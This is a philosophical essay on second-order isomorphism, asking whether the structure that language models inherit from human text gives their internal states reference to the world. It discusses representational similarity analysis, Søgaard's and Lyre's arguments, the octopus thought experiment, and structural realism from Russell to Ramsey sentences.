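# Second-order isomorphism and the structure language models inherit from human descriptions

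## Second-order isomorphism and the path from world to text to model

Second-order isomorphism is a match between the relations among a set of things and the relations among their representations. The idea comes from psychology. In its best-known statement, from 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that an internal representation of a shape need not have that shape, so long as similar shapes have similar representations. Neuroscientists later based a measurement method on the idea, and philosophers and computer scientists now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the distances among these lists can resemble the relations among the things the words name. A model trained only on text inherits this resemblance from what people wrote about those things, without any direct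 contact with them. Philosophers disagree about whether a resemblance inherited in this way is enough for the model's internal states to represent the world.

### The shapes of states

For a long time, the usual explanation of how a mental state can represent a thing was that the state resembles it. On this account, which goes back to Aristotle, the representation of a tomato has something of the tomato's redness and roundness. Such a likeness between a single thing and its representation is a first-order isomorphism. Nobody now expects to find anything red or round in the brain of a person looking at a tomato. Even if the brain did hold a perfect small copy of the scene, some further process would still have to recognise the tomato in it, so the likeness would also only postpone the problem. This objection appears in both Shepard and Chipman's paper and a later review, *Renewing the respect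 for similarity*.

Shepard and Chipman looked for a match between the relations among things and the relations among their representations. They wrote that the representation of a square need not be square, but it should have a closer functional relation to the representation of a rectangle than to that of "a green flash or the taste of a persimmon".

Shepard and Chipman tested the idea on the shapes of 15 American states. Judges assessed how similar the shapes were in each of the 105 possible pairs. In one condition they had only the states' names and had to imagine the outlines; in the other they could see the outlines. Shepard and Chipman then turned the judgments into maps by multidimensional scaling, which places one point per item so that the distances between points follow the similarities as closely as possible. The maps agreed surprisingly well from judge to judge, and states of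 similar elongation and outline lay near each other. Names produced very much the same map as outlines did.

Judgments about the states' shapes made from their names alone tracked the relations among the real shapes, even though a name like "Colorado" does not resemble the state's outline. This is good evidence that whatever the judges recalled from memory preserved those relations. It is weaker evidence about the names themselves, because the judges had seen maps and the names prompted them to recall what they had seen. A language model has the names and many sentences about the states, but no memory of a map.

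A 2026 study, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, comes somewhat closer to the model's situation. It compared similarity judgments of photographs of natural scenes with similarity judgments of sentences describing the same scenes, and the two matched closely. The sentence judgments also predicted the brain responses of a separate group who viewed the scenes, even when the people judging the sentences had not yet seen the photographs, though they had seen things of the same kinds all their lives.

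### What an isomorphism preserves

In a simple example, four towns lie along a straight road. Bray is 10 km past Arden, Colne is 20 km past Bray, and Dorn is 40 km past Colne. The piano notes C, C sharp, E flat and G, in rising order, correspond to the towns in road order. The table gives the six distances between towns, the six intervals between notes, and six invented distances, used later, between the vectors a language model might have for the town names.

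| Pair of towns | Road distance (km) | Interval (semitones) | Distance in an imagined model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arden–Bray | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Bray–Colne | 20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Arden–Colne | 30 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Colne–Dorn | 40 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Bray–Dorn | 60 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Arden–Dorn | 70 | 7 | 0.50 |

The notes are second-order isomorphic to the towns, even though no note resembles a town. One pair of towns is closer together than another exactly when the matching pair of notes is, and in this case the proportions between distances also match.

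Let f be a mapping from one set to another, R a relation on the first set, and S its counterpart on the second. The mapping is a homomorphism if S holds among the images whenever R holds among the originals, that is, if R(x, y) implies S(f(x), f(y)). It is an isomorphism if it also pairs the members of the two sets one to one, with none left over, and the implication holds in both directions. In the example, R relates four places ("x and y lie closer together than z and w"), but the definition is the same.

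A homomorphism can lose information. Suppose the road runs from west to east, and a crude map shows only two regions, "west", which contains Arden and Bray, and "east", which contains Colne and Dorn. The map preserves the relation "is no further east than": if it holds between two towns, it holds between their regions. The reverse is not always true, since Bray is further east than Arden but their region is the same. Most real representations are like this map or rougher, because they preserve a pattern with some errors. A structural correspondence is any mapping that preserves a pattern of relations, exactly or approximately.

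The example also shows that such a correspondence settles little by itself. Four notes with the same spacing higher up the keyboard would match the towns equally well. The original notes also match any other four items with the same spacing, such as four prices, so something else must make them represent these towns. This looseness underlies Newman's objection in the philosophy of science, which is that knowing only the structure of something tells us almost nothing about it. The notes preserve the relations among the towns but do not specify the relata, the philosophical term for the things that stand in a relation.

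### From states to seen shapes

Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, developed the proposal into a theory of how a visual system could work. His system has a small number of modules, each tuned to one reference shape. A module's response weakens gradually as the shape in view becomes less similar to its reference shape. Together, the responses represent a new shape by its similarities to the reference shapes. A system with modules for camels and leopards can represent a giraffe by its similarity to both, without a giraffe module.

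Edelman also distinguished degrees of faithfulness in representation. The weakest requires only that different things have different representations, which doesn't help with anything new because it carries no information about which things are alike. A more faithful representation preserves each thing's nearest neighbour, and a still more faithful one preserves the rank order of all the distances. With enough points, one can in principle use the full rank order to recover the original layout, apart from its size, position and orientation, without knowing the distances themselves.

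The experiments he cited had an advantage over the one on American states because the experimenters chose the true layout. Florin Cutzu and Edelman generated three-dimensional animal-like shapes on a computer from a set of adjustable parameters, arranged them in a known pattern, and measured how similar people judged them to be. Scaling the responses recovered the pattern. In one experiment, the recovered layout matched the true one with a coefficient of 0.99, compared with an average of 0.86 for random reorderings of the points. When the experimenters scrambled the animals' parts into star-like nonsense objects, scaling recovered the pattern less accurately.

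For language models too, a high coefficient means little until one knows what chance would produce. But in Edelman's theory, light from the object reaches the eye and activates the modules, so there is no question about which object the resulting pattern represents. A system that learns from text has no such contact with most of what the text describes.

### How a model gets a space of its own

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the training of a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a program splits a body of text, often trillions of words long, into tokens (whole words or pieces of words), and the model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token given the ones before. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information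 from the other tokens, weighted by how much they matter in the context. The vector for "it" can therefore come to carry information about what "it" refers to. After every prediction, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error. Posttraining then adapts the model for conversation, first with sample exchanges and then with human rankings of its answers.

Here, a text-trained model is one whose training data are text only, whatever feedback it receives later. Its vectors form an embedding space with measurable distances and directions. This space becomes structured because words that appear in similar contexts call for similar predictions. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" come before and after much the same words, so a model that gives them similar vectors can reuse what it learns about one for the other. Pretraining does not directly reward a match between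 the vectors and the world, but a match can arise where it helps the model predict what people write, because people write a good deal about how the world is arranged.

Representational similarity analysis measures the match. The researcher picks a set of items, records how each of two systems represents them, lists all the pairwise distances within each system, and calculates the correlation between the two lists. *Representational geometry*, a review of the method in neuroscience, explains that comparing distances lets researchers compare two brain regions, or a brain and a computer model, without first establishing which unit in one corresponds to which unit in the other. The systems can also differ in scale. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, a tutorial, introduces the technique with the urban layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which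 can be compared even though São Paulo is many times larger.

*The topology of representational geometry* reports that the usual measure in neuroimaging is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances. The imagined model in the table swaps Bray–Colne with Arden–Colne and Bray–Dorn with Arden–Dorn, so four of the six ranks are off by one. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs. Here it gives 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. Four names allow only 24 labellings, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence.

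Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, ran an analysis of this kind inside Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They asked whether the model arranges words for states of water, such as "slush", "icy water" and "steam", in the way it arranges temperatures in degrees. To isolate a vector for each concept, they averaged the model's internal activity over passages that express the concept and subtracted the average over passages that do not. They then compared the steps between concepts. For example, the step from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C. They tested whether similar steps between water words correspond to similar steps between temperatures.

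The correlation was 0.62 across 18 water words and 49 steps. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels many times and recomputed it, the average was 0.31. This baseline is well above zero because any two steps that share an endpoint resemble each other, whatever the labels. The real result was still well above the baseline, since 95% of the shuffles gave correlations below about 0.41. A step among the water words and its counterpart in degrees pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a mean cosine of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Because the two domains were alike in their arrangement but not in these directions, the researchers describe them as partially second-order isomorphic.

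This is a fair demonstration that training on text can build relational patterns that nobody designed, but it does not compare the model with water. Both sides of the correlation come from inside the model, and the connection to real temperatures depends on values that the researchers assigned to the words, 1 °C for slush and 105 °C for steam. Representational similarity analysis in general also depends on the researcher for this connection. It does not require matching the units of two systems, but the researcher must still say which item in one corresponds to which item in the other before correlating their similarities. In a study of vision this pairing is uncontroversial, because the experimenter shows the picture and records the response. For a text-trained model, much of the dispute is about what pairs a vector with a thing.

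### World, perception, text, model

The path from the world to such a model has three links. People perceive things and form beliefs about them. Some of those people, the describers, write down some of what they perceive and believe. The model then learns from their writing.

The first link runs from the actual distances to what travellers believe about them, and tired travellers on the road from Arden to Dorn may believe that the last stretch is longer than it is. Perception can also lose a whole dimension, as when a person with no colour vision sees a scene. The second link runs from belief to text. A writer may put down "Bray is a short walk from Arden" and leave out the kilometres, or leave out Bray altogether because every reader knows where it is. The third link runs from text to model. The model learns which words occur together, so its vectors reflect how often people write about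 a place as well as where it lies. Each link may preserve the pattern fairly well without the whole path doing so. Even if the whole path did preserve it, there would still be a philosophical question about whether this gave the model's states distal content, which here means content about the towns themselves rather than the words the model learns from.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the standard statement of the difficulty in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is extremely good at statistics. It learns which words appear in similar contexts and eventually predicts B's replies to A with great accuracy. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering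 A in B's place.

O handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it worked out. O does not know what a coconut or a rope is and cannot build anything, though it may get by with a reply such as "Great job!", modelled on B's past replies to similar news. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and urgently asks for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which generally concerns something outside language. They argue that a learner with access only to the expressions has no way to work out what speakers intend. When O's answers seem to make sense, it is because A interprets them that way.

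The story contains a prediction about what a system that learns from text can say, and a claim about meaning. The prediction now looks wrong, because present-day models readily give sensible advice about bears and sticks. But they have an advantage over O, which overheard only two people, while the models learned from the writing of millions, many of whom described bears. The claim about meaning does not depend on O giving bad answers. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition can hold that a model's excellent advice is still meaningful only to its reader.

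The definition's consequences may not follow from the training set-up alone. Millière and Buckner accept that a model's training data plausibly constrains what it can represent, but they warn against inferring that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, which they call the redescription fallacy. The octopus also acquires more than a list of likely replies. By learning which words behave alike, it develops something like an embedding space, whose patterns may well correspond to patterns on the islands. Bender and Koller's argument leaves open how much that correspondence matters.

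Many current models also train on images or sound, so text is no longer their only source of information about the world. But it is still the main source for a large share of what any model can discuss, since pictures convey little about subjects like inflation, the Peace of Westphalia or the inside of a proton. Studying models trained only on text isolates what text alone can contribute.

There are five main positions on that contribution. The first holds that shared structure is enough for reference. If the model's pattern matches the pattern in human minds, and that pattern matches the world, then the model's pattern also matches the world and its states refer to things. The second holds that models know the relations among things but not the things related, much as some philosophers of science hold that we can learn the structure of the unobserved world from physics, but not the nature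 of the things that have that structure. The third holds that a text-trained model represents human descriptions rather than the world they describe. The fourth holds that even a good correspondence counts as representation only when the system's own processing uses it and succeeds at some task because of it. The fifth explains reference by history rather than structure. It holds that a model's words refer because the model acquired them from people whose words already referred, through a chain of uses that leads back to the things first named.

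## The view that shared structure is enough for reference

On the most optimistic view, the structure a text-trained model inherits is enough for its internal states to refer to things in the world. Søgaard has argued for this since 2022 and does so again in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), though he now also gives chains of communication a role. Lyre reaches a similar conclusion in *Understanding AI* (2024) with a more philosophical argument. Both rely on second-order isomorphism. They hold that the vectors for "dog", "wolf" and "trout" are arranged in a way that matches the relations among the animals, and that this match helps give the vectors their content.

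### The transitivity argument

An essay by the blogger Philosophy Bear (2022), who wrote the first version in 2019, gives the opening steps plainly. The relations between words in a language mirror the relations between things. Models are transitive, in the sense that a model of a model of something is itself a model of that thing. A good enough statistical model of words is therefore implicitly a model of the world. The essay concludes that such a model has a kind of understanding of how the world works. To get from there to reference, the argument needs one more premise. In full, it runs:

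1. The patterns in text resemble the patterns in the world. (Empirical.)
2. The patterns in a trained model's embedding space resemble the patterns in text. (Empirical.)
3. If A resembles B in structure, and B resembles C, then A resembles C. (Mathematical.)
4. So the patterns in the model resemble the patterns in the world. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. If a system's structure resembles the world's, each of its states has content about the thing in the corresponding place. (Philosophical.)
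6. So the model's states have distal content.

The claim that text resembles the world rests on how people come to write it. Philosophy Bear quotes another forum writer, who observes that "dogs are mammals" appears more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Philosophy Bear concedes that, strictly, only true sentences mirror the world, and that everyday language matches it inexactly. How good the match is for colours, places and pictures has to be measured.

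Søgaard explains the model's resemblance to text by noting that most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training data. They have to predict the rest, and to do that well they must learn the patterns that make one continuation more likely than another.

The claim about composition can be proved when the matches are exact. Let f map each thing to its word and g map each word to its vector. Suppose R(x, y) holds among things exactly when S(f(x), f(y)) holds among words, and S(u, v) holds among words exactly when T(g(u), g(v)) holds among vectors. Substituting f(x) for u and f(y) for v shows that R(x, y) holds exactly when T(g(f(x)), g(f(y))) does.

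The proof requires the same relation S in both halves. But text might be linked to the world by what sentences assert, while the model is linked to text by something closer to which words occur together. For example, "No dog is a reptile" puts "dog" and "reptile" in the same sentence but asserts that no animal is both. The proof also requires exact matches. Real matches are approximate, so whether resemblance survives a series of them is a separate problem.

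No measurement of how closely two structures match could establish that the resemblance gives one of them content. Goldstein and Levinstein make a safer claim in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They argue that language models meet five conditions that theories of representation impose, including matching structure and carrying information about the world. If they are right, it matters less whether matching structure would be enough by itself. The view discussed in this section requires it to be enough, or nearly so.

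### Games, mirrors and Papageno

Philosophy Bear's main example is chess. Someone had trained GPT-2, an early language model, on written records of games, and it began to pick up patterns among symbols such as "d5" that match the patterns of play, so that the rules of chess became the grammar of the notation. Goldstein and Levinstein describe firmer evidence from Othello, a simpler board game. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. They then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes had an error rate of 1.7%.

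Board games are an unusually easy case, though. As Lyre points out, a bishop's meaning is just its role in the game, and chess pieces refer to nothing outside the game. A system that has learned a bishop's role has learned everything a bishop means. The word "dog" has a role in language too, but it also refers to animals outside language.

Lyre separates three kinds of grounding, his term for whatever gives a system's states their meaning. Functional grounding comes from the roles that states play in relation to each other, social grounding from taking part in a community's use of language, and causal grounding from contact with things. He thinks language models have a fair amount of functional grounding and a little social grounding. A text-trained model has no direct causal grounding, but the people who wrote its training text had contact with things, and he compares that text to "a huge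 mirror of the world". A model that extracts the world's regularities from this text has what he calls indirect causal grounding.

His main evidence for this is that the arrangement of models' internal states follows relations of meaning, and he cites studies of colour and geography, among others. He adds that the models' success would otherwise be mysterious. He also thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who holds that models behave as if they understood but that their states mean nothing. Philosophers usually posit mental representations to explain behaviour, so a sceptic who accepts the behaviour but denies the representations needs another explanation.

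A sceptic can reply that the model's structure may explain its behaviour whatever the structure refers to. A model with the right pattern around "bear" will give the same good advice about bears whether its states refer to bears or to nothing. Lyre himself notes that some theories tie content to things outside the system, and so give that content no causal role in what the system does. On such a theory, good behaviour is strong evidence that the model has the right structure but only weak evidence that its states refer to anything.

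He also offers a thought experiment. Papageno has grown up in a bare room with no direct contact with the outside world. He has unlimited newspapers, books, radio and telephone calls, but no pictures. It seems wrong to say that his words mean nothing, and Lyre considers his situation essentially the same as a language model's. In later versions, Papageno gets pictures and television, then direct perception, and finally a body that can act, so grounding comes in degrees.

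The comparison makes the model's position look somewhat better than it is, because Papageno can hear, touch the walls and ask the person on the telephone what a word means. A model in pretraining can do none of this.

It is also unclear how much Lyre's account relies on structure to explain reference. If a random process happened to print the same trillions of words, with no people behind them, a model trained on the printout would have exactly the same embedding space. Its states would refer to dogs just as well if structure is enough for reference, but not if reference requires that the writers had contact with dogs. Lyre's phrase "indirect causal grounding" suggests that he thinks this contact is required.

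### Dictionaries without examples

Søgaard's best-known argument is closer to a purely structural one. It depends on a distinction between inferential semantics, which covers relations among words (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), and referential semantics, which covers the relation between words and things. Many of his opponents accept that models have inferential semantics but deny that they have referential semantics. He replies that if models learned only relations among words, no one could extract a bilingual dictionary from separately trained embedding spaces without example translations. Since people do extract such dictionaries, he concludes that models must learn something more.

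The extraction starts with two embedding spaces, one built from English text and the other from German text. A program begins with an arbitrary mapping from each English vector to a point in the German space. A second program, the discriminator, receives a batch of real German vectors mixed with mapped English ones and learns to tell them apart. The first program then adjusts its mapping so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. The two take turns until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. The cloud of mapped English vectors should then have the same shape and position as the German cloud. To translate "dog", one finds the German vector nearest to its mapped vector, which should be the one for "Hund".

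Neither program is given any pairs of matching English and German words. Earlier methods needed some pairs, but the numbers from 1 to 50 or a few dozen loan words were enough. Machine translation programs can start from the resulting word-for-word dictionary and then improve by translating in both directions.

The towns on the road from Arden to Dorn show why this is possible. Suppose someone knows the distances among the four towns and the intervals among the four notes, but not which note goes with which town. Only one of the 24 possible pairings keeps the proportions, because the gaps of 10, 20 and 40 km are all different. If the gaps were equal, the reversed pairing would fit just as well, and no calculation could distinguish them. Alignment without examples therefore depends on irregularity, and the vocabulary of a language has plenty of it, since some words have many close neighbours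 and others have few.

The results are real, but they don't quite support Søgaard's conclusion. The procedure uses only the relations among English vectors and the relations among German ones. If each model had learned only how words relate to each other, and if those relations are much the same in both languages, the procedure would produce the same dictionary. An opponent who thinks that models have only inferential semantics can therefore accept all of these results.

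The dictionaries do support a claim about where the patterns come from. English and German could have had very different patterns of use, and the obvious reason they don't is that their speakers live in the same world and write about the same things. Their similar bodies and interests presumably help too. So the argument is good evidence that text resembles the world, or at least the world as people experience it, but it doesn't show that resemblance is enough for content.

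### Translating whole passages

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something similar to the example of German and English words, but with embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They conjecture that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge on a universal structure, even when their designs and training texts differ. If so, a program should be able to learn to translate one model's vectors into another's without any passage that both models have embedded.

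Their system, vec2vec, maps vectors from each model into a shared intermediate space and from there into either model's space. It uses discriminators, as dictionary extraction does, and adds three requirements. First, a vector mapped into the shared space and back to its own space should return almost unchanged. Second, the same should hold for a vector translated into the other model's space and back. Third, passages that are similar before translation should be similar after it. For one pair of models, dropping either the second or the third requirement cut the accuracy from 91% to zero.

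Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million short passages from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. For the main test, they embedded new passages with both models, translated the first model's vectors, and checked whether the closest of 8,192 vectors from the second model came from the same passage. The table gives the range of results across pairs of models built on different base networks.

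| Test material | Candidates | Right passage ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search queries and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Queries and answers, one model partly trained on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The scores on the first test are far above chance, which is about 0.01%. They are also fairly clean evidence, because these pairs of models matched almost nothing without translation. The table leaves out pairs built on the same base network, whose vectors matched almost perfectly before any translation.

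The results for medical records are much weaker, which suggests that part of what the translators learned was specific to the training material. The method is also sensitive to training conditions. Jha and colleagues ran the training from several random starting points and kept the best result. In a separate test, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from one of the two models, but 1% with 10,000.

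They then tried to recover the content of documents from translated vectors alone. For some pairs of models, software extracted information from as many as 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, including names, dates and lunch orders. The match in structure revealed what the unlabelled vectors were about because the researchers could already query the second model with English sentences. A match between two unknown databases would not have revealed the content of either.

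### Matching models to brains

A brain might seem a better comparison for a language model than another text model, since two text models may be too similar. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, compared 14 language models from three families with brain scans that track blood flow. One set of scans came from eight people reading from a Harry Potter book, and the other came from 19 people listening to stories. The scans are slow compared with reading, so the researchers smoothed the signal around each word to estimate the response to it. For the models, they averaged each word's vectors over the sentences in which it occurred.

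They compared the brain responses with the models' word vectors in three ways, including representational similarity analysis and Procrustes analysis. For the Procrustes analysis, they took about 950 known pairs of words and brain responses and found the rotation that best mapped the responses onto the word vectors. They then applied this rotation to the responses for held-out words and listed the nearest word vectors. For the Harry Potter recordings, which contain 1,291 different words, the right word was among the nearest ten about a quarter of the time in the best cases. Chance would give less than 1%, and an older method that assigns each word a single fixed vector gave less than 7%. Larger models matched the brain better by all three methods.

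It is hard to see how a text-trained model could have acquired such a substantial correspondence unless text preserves much of how people organise what they read. Its bearing on reference is less clear. The researchers supplied the pairs, so the study does not show that structure alone can find the right match. The brains were also responding to words, and the words that the method decoded correctly included "Potter", the name of a fictional wizard, and "would", which doesn't name anything.

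Li and colleagues note that language models also match each other across languages and match computer vision models, so the brain recordings match these too "by transitivity". They call this only suggestive of a role in grounding. However, three words in four are missing from the top ten, so the theorem about exact matches does little to support that inference.

### Weak and strong reference

German vectors and brain scans are themselves representations, which limits what alignment with them can show. Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing weak reference, a relation between a model's words and some other representation of the world, from strong reference, a relation between the words and the world itself. He claims empirical support only for weak reference.

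Pictures look like the best chance of going further, because a camera has contact with the things it photographs. Bender and Koller, who devised the octopus story, also described a system that learns from English text and separately from a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They thought such a system could not be expected to say how many dogs are jumping in a new picture. If software could align the words with the pictures unaided, that would undermine their argument. Søgaard reports that language models and vision models align with very little supervision. That is close to what he needs, but the alignment still requires some supervision. Even alignment without any would only match word vectors with image vectors. The image vectors are connected to dogs by light from dogs reaching a camera, which is a causal relation rather than a structural one.

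Søgaard replies that demanding strong reference holds models to a standard that human speakers don't meet, since people generally have no direct access to things in the world either, only to representations of them. On this view, models of other languages, vision models and brain recordings all represent "the world for us", and a language model that aligns with them refers to the same world that its users talk about.

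This is a serious reply, but it confuses how people know about things with what their words refer to. A hiker knows about a bear only through sight and hearing, and so, in a sense, through representations. It doesn't follow that the hiker's word "bear" refers to a representation. The hiker is afraid of the animal. If human words do refer to the animal, then people have the relation that Søgaard calls strong, and a model that matches a human brain would share it only if reference passes from one structure to another whenever the two match. The transitivity argument relies on the same philosophical premise.

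It is also unclear whether the reference in these experiments belongs to the model or the researcher, since the researcher computes the mapping from word vectors to brain responses and the model does not contain it. Søgaard describes the position as giving models "latent" referential semantics, which seems right if it means that their states are ready for someone to connect them with things. He also argues in the model's favour that its own processing uses the structure, and that Newman's objection fails because the measure of distance in a vector space is fixed in advance. Both arguments, however, rely on more than structural resemblance alone.

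Someone who thinks human words refer only to the world as people represent it can accept Søgaard's conclusion as it stands, since models and people would then be in the same position. For anyone else, the alignment results are also consistent with a more modest claim, that a model could have learned a great deal about how things are related without its states referring to any of them.

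## The view that models know relations but not the things related

Some philosophers of science hold an equally modest view of human knowledge, called epistemic structural realism. They think we can know the structure of the unobserved world but not the nature of the things that have it. On this view, a physicist can learn how electrons are related to each other and to everything else, but not what an electron is in itself. The corresponding view about a text-trained model is that it can know how dogs, wolves and trout are related without knowing what any of them is. Epistemic structural realism rests mainly on an argument from perception and an argument from the history of physics, and both are somewhat weaker when applied to text.

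### From percepts to their causes

Bertrand Russell's *The analysis of matter* (1927) gives the argument from perception. Russell starts from percepts, such as patches of colour, noises and smells, which people know directly. They know everything else, such as tables and rabbits, only as the causes of percepts. He argues that we can infer only the structure of these causes from our percepts.

For Russell, two relations have the same structure when they are isomorphic, and they then share all their logical properties. For example, if one is transitive (whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c), so is the other. If someone sees two lamps in different directions, the lamps must differ in some physical respect that corresponds to the difference in how they look. The observer may infer that physical directions have the same mathematical properties as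 seen directions, but not that the two are otherwise alike. Similarly, we can put colours and sounds in order and infer a corresponding order among their causes, but not what those causes are. Russell thought this was why our knowledge of physics is mathematical.

Psillos (2001), in *Is Structural Realism Possible?*, calls this route from experience to the world the "upward path" and criticises it. He also named one of the principles it relies on, the Helmholtz-Weyl principle, which is that different percepts have different causes. Votsis (2005), in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*, adds a mirroring principle, which he says Psillos missed: relations among percepts have the same logical and mathematical properties as relations among their causes. Let c(p) be the cause of percept p. The principles are then:

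- Helmholtz-Weyl: if p ≠ q, then c(p) ≠ c(q).
- Mirroring: for each relation P among percepts there is a relation C among causes such that P(p, q) holds exactly when C(c(p), c(q)) does.

The Helmholtz-Weyl principle guarantees only that there are at least as many causes as percepts. Psillos objects that this is too weak to reveal how the causes are arranged. Adding the converse, that different causes have different percepts, would give a one-to-one match, but it would also rule out any structure in the world that people fail to perceive. Votsis replies that the mirroring principle shows how the causes are arranged and that Russell never needed the converse. Russell rejected it because a man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he is frowning. Percepts can therefore match part of the world's structure even if people don't perceive the rest.

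This seems a fair reply, but it depends heavily on the mirroring principle, and Votsis admits that Russell is not clear about why we should accept it. *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism but were afraid to ask* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011), a survey of the debate, offers a better defence of the Helmholtz-Weyl principle. It argues that if the same tiger kept producing different percepts in the same person, it would be a miracle if that person could recognise and avoid it.

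### What survives a change of theory

The argument from history begins with theories that worked but turned out to be wrong about what exists. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel held that light consists of vibrations in an elastic solid, the ether, that fills space. His equations predicted the behaviour of light well. They reappeared unchanged in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field, which later replaced the ether theory.

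The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) explains how John Worrall used this case in 1989 to reconcile two opposing arguments. One is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The other is that many successful past theories were wrong about what exists, so today's probably are too. Worrall answered that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure, so his success was no miracle. We should therefore expect the structure of present theories to survive even if electrons, like the ether, turn out not to exist.

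Philosophers disagree about how typical this case is. Worrall accepts that equations rarely survive intact, and that more often an old equation reappears as a limiting case of a new one, as Newton's equation of motion does in general relativity. Psillos argues that more than structure survived the change from Fresnel to Maxwell, including the principle of the conservation of energy. According to Frigg and Votsis, some structural realists reply that this principle is purely structural.

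Applied to text-trained models, Worrall's reasoning supports only the conclusion that a successful model has much of the structure right. This is weaker than what Lyre concludes from such models' success, and even a sceptic about reference can accept it.

### Building a Ramsey sentence

To state exactly what a theory implies about structure, many structural realists use a device of the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Take a theory with two sentences:

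1. Every rock that fogs a photographic plate contains radium.
2. Every rock that contains radium makes a Geiger counter click.

Anyone can see a fogged plate or hear a click, but nobody can see that a rock contains radium. Let F stand for "fogs a plate", R for "contains radium" and C for "makes a counter click", and let x range over rocks. The first step is to join the two sentences into one:

∀x(Fx → Rx) ∧ ∀x(Rx → Cx)

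The next step is to replace the unobservable predicate R, wherever it occurs, with a variable X. The last is to put "there is some property X such that" in front:

∃X[∀x(Fx → Xx) ∧ ∀x(Xx → Cx)]

In words, there is some property that every plate-fogging rock has, and every rock with that property makes a counter click. This sentence leaves out the word "radium" but still predicts that a rock that fogs a plate will make a counter click. A Ramsey sentence always has the same observable consequences as the original theory. Anyone who accepts it is still committed to the existence of an unobserved property. The philosopher Grover Maxwell used Ramsey sentences to argue that structure is all we know of unobserved things and all that our words for them mean.

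### Words in place of percepts

One can restate Russell's argument for a text-trained model by replacing percepts with words, and the causes of percepts with the things words name. The Helmholtz-Weyl principle then becomes the claim that different words name different things, and the mirroring principle becomes the claim that relations among words mirror relations among things.

Synonyms such as "woodchuck" and "groundhog" are an obvious exception to the claim that different words name different things. They are a minor problem, because writers use the two words in much the same way and a model can give them similar vectors. Gottlob Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star is harder. Both are Venus, but people once took them for different bodies, and a model trained only on writing from that time could have two quite distinct vectors for one planet. Differences in tone raise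 another problem. "Died" and "passed away" describe the same event, but writers use them in different contexts. The writer's tact causes the difference in wording, not a difference in the event. So the principle does better if the causes of a word include the people who wrote it, but then what we learn from it is partly about those people.

Ambiguity is a less serious problem, though it looks just as bad. The word "bat" names both an animal and a piece of sports equipment, so different things have the same word. This violates only the converse principle, which Russell did not rely on. It could still distort the relations among words, because a single vector for "bat" would have to lie near both "cave" and "cricket". Language models largely avoid this problem because a word's vector changes with its context.

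Whether relations among words mirror relations among things depends on which relation among words one chooses. Similarity of use is symmetric, so if "iron" is used like "mercury", then "mercury" is used like "iron". "Denser than" is asymmetric (mercury is denser than iron, but not the reverse), which means no measure of similarity can mirror it by itself. The order of words along a direction in the embedding space could mirror it. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites a study that found such scales in models' vectors, running from "small" to "big" and from "safe" to "dangerous".

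Talk of absent things is the hardest case. *The analysis of matter* explains perception by chains of causes that preserve structure. The light from a printed page keeps the arrangement of the letters, and when distance or a defective eye destroys that arrangement, the page cannot be read. Writing about the world has no such check. A person can write about a bear with no bear nearby, or about things that do not exist. "Unicorn" and "phoenix" may have different neighbours in an embedding space, but there are no unicorns or phoenixes whose relations could match those between the words. One of Russell's own examples of shared structure is a phonetically spelt book, which matches the sounds of someone reading it aloud. The spelling rules that guarantee this match do not ensure that the book matches what it describes.

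Structural realists can explain how descriptions of some nonexistent things still get real relations right. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. But they correctly treated burning, breathing and the roasting of metals as one kind of process, and smelting as its reverse. A model trained only on their writing could learn this grouping along with the mistake. The phlogiston theorists were trying to explain experiments, and experiments could prove them wrong, while stories about unicorns have no such constraint. The mirroring principle is therefore most plausible for text whose writers had a reason to get the relations right and a way to find out when they hadn't.

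### How much a model could know

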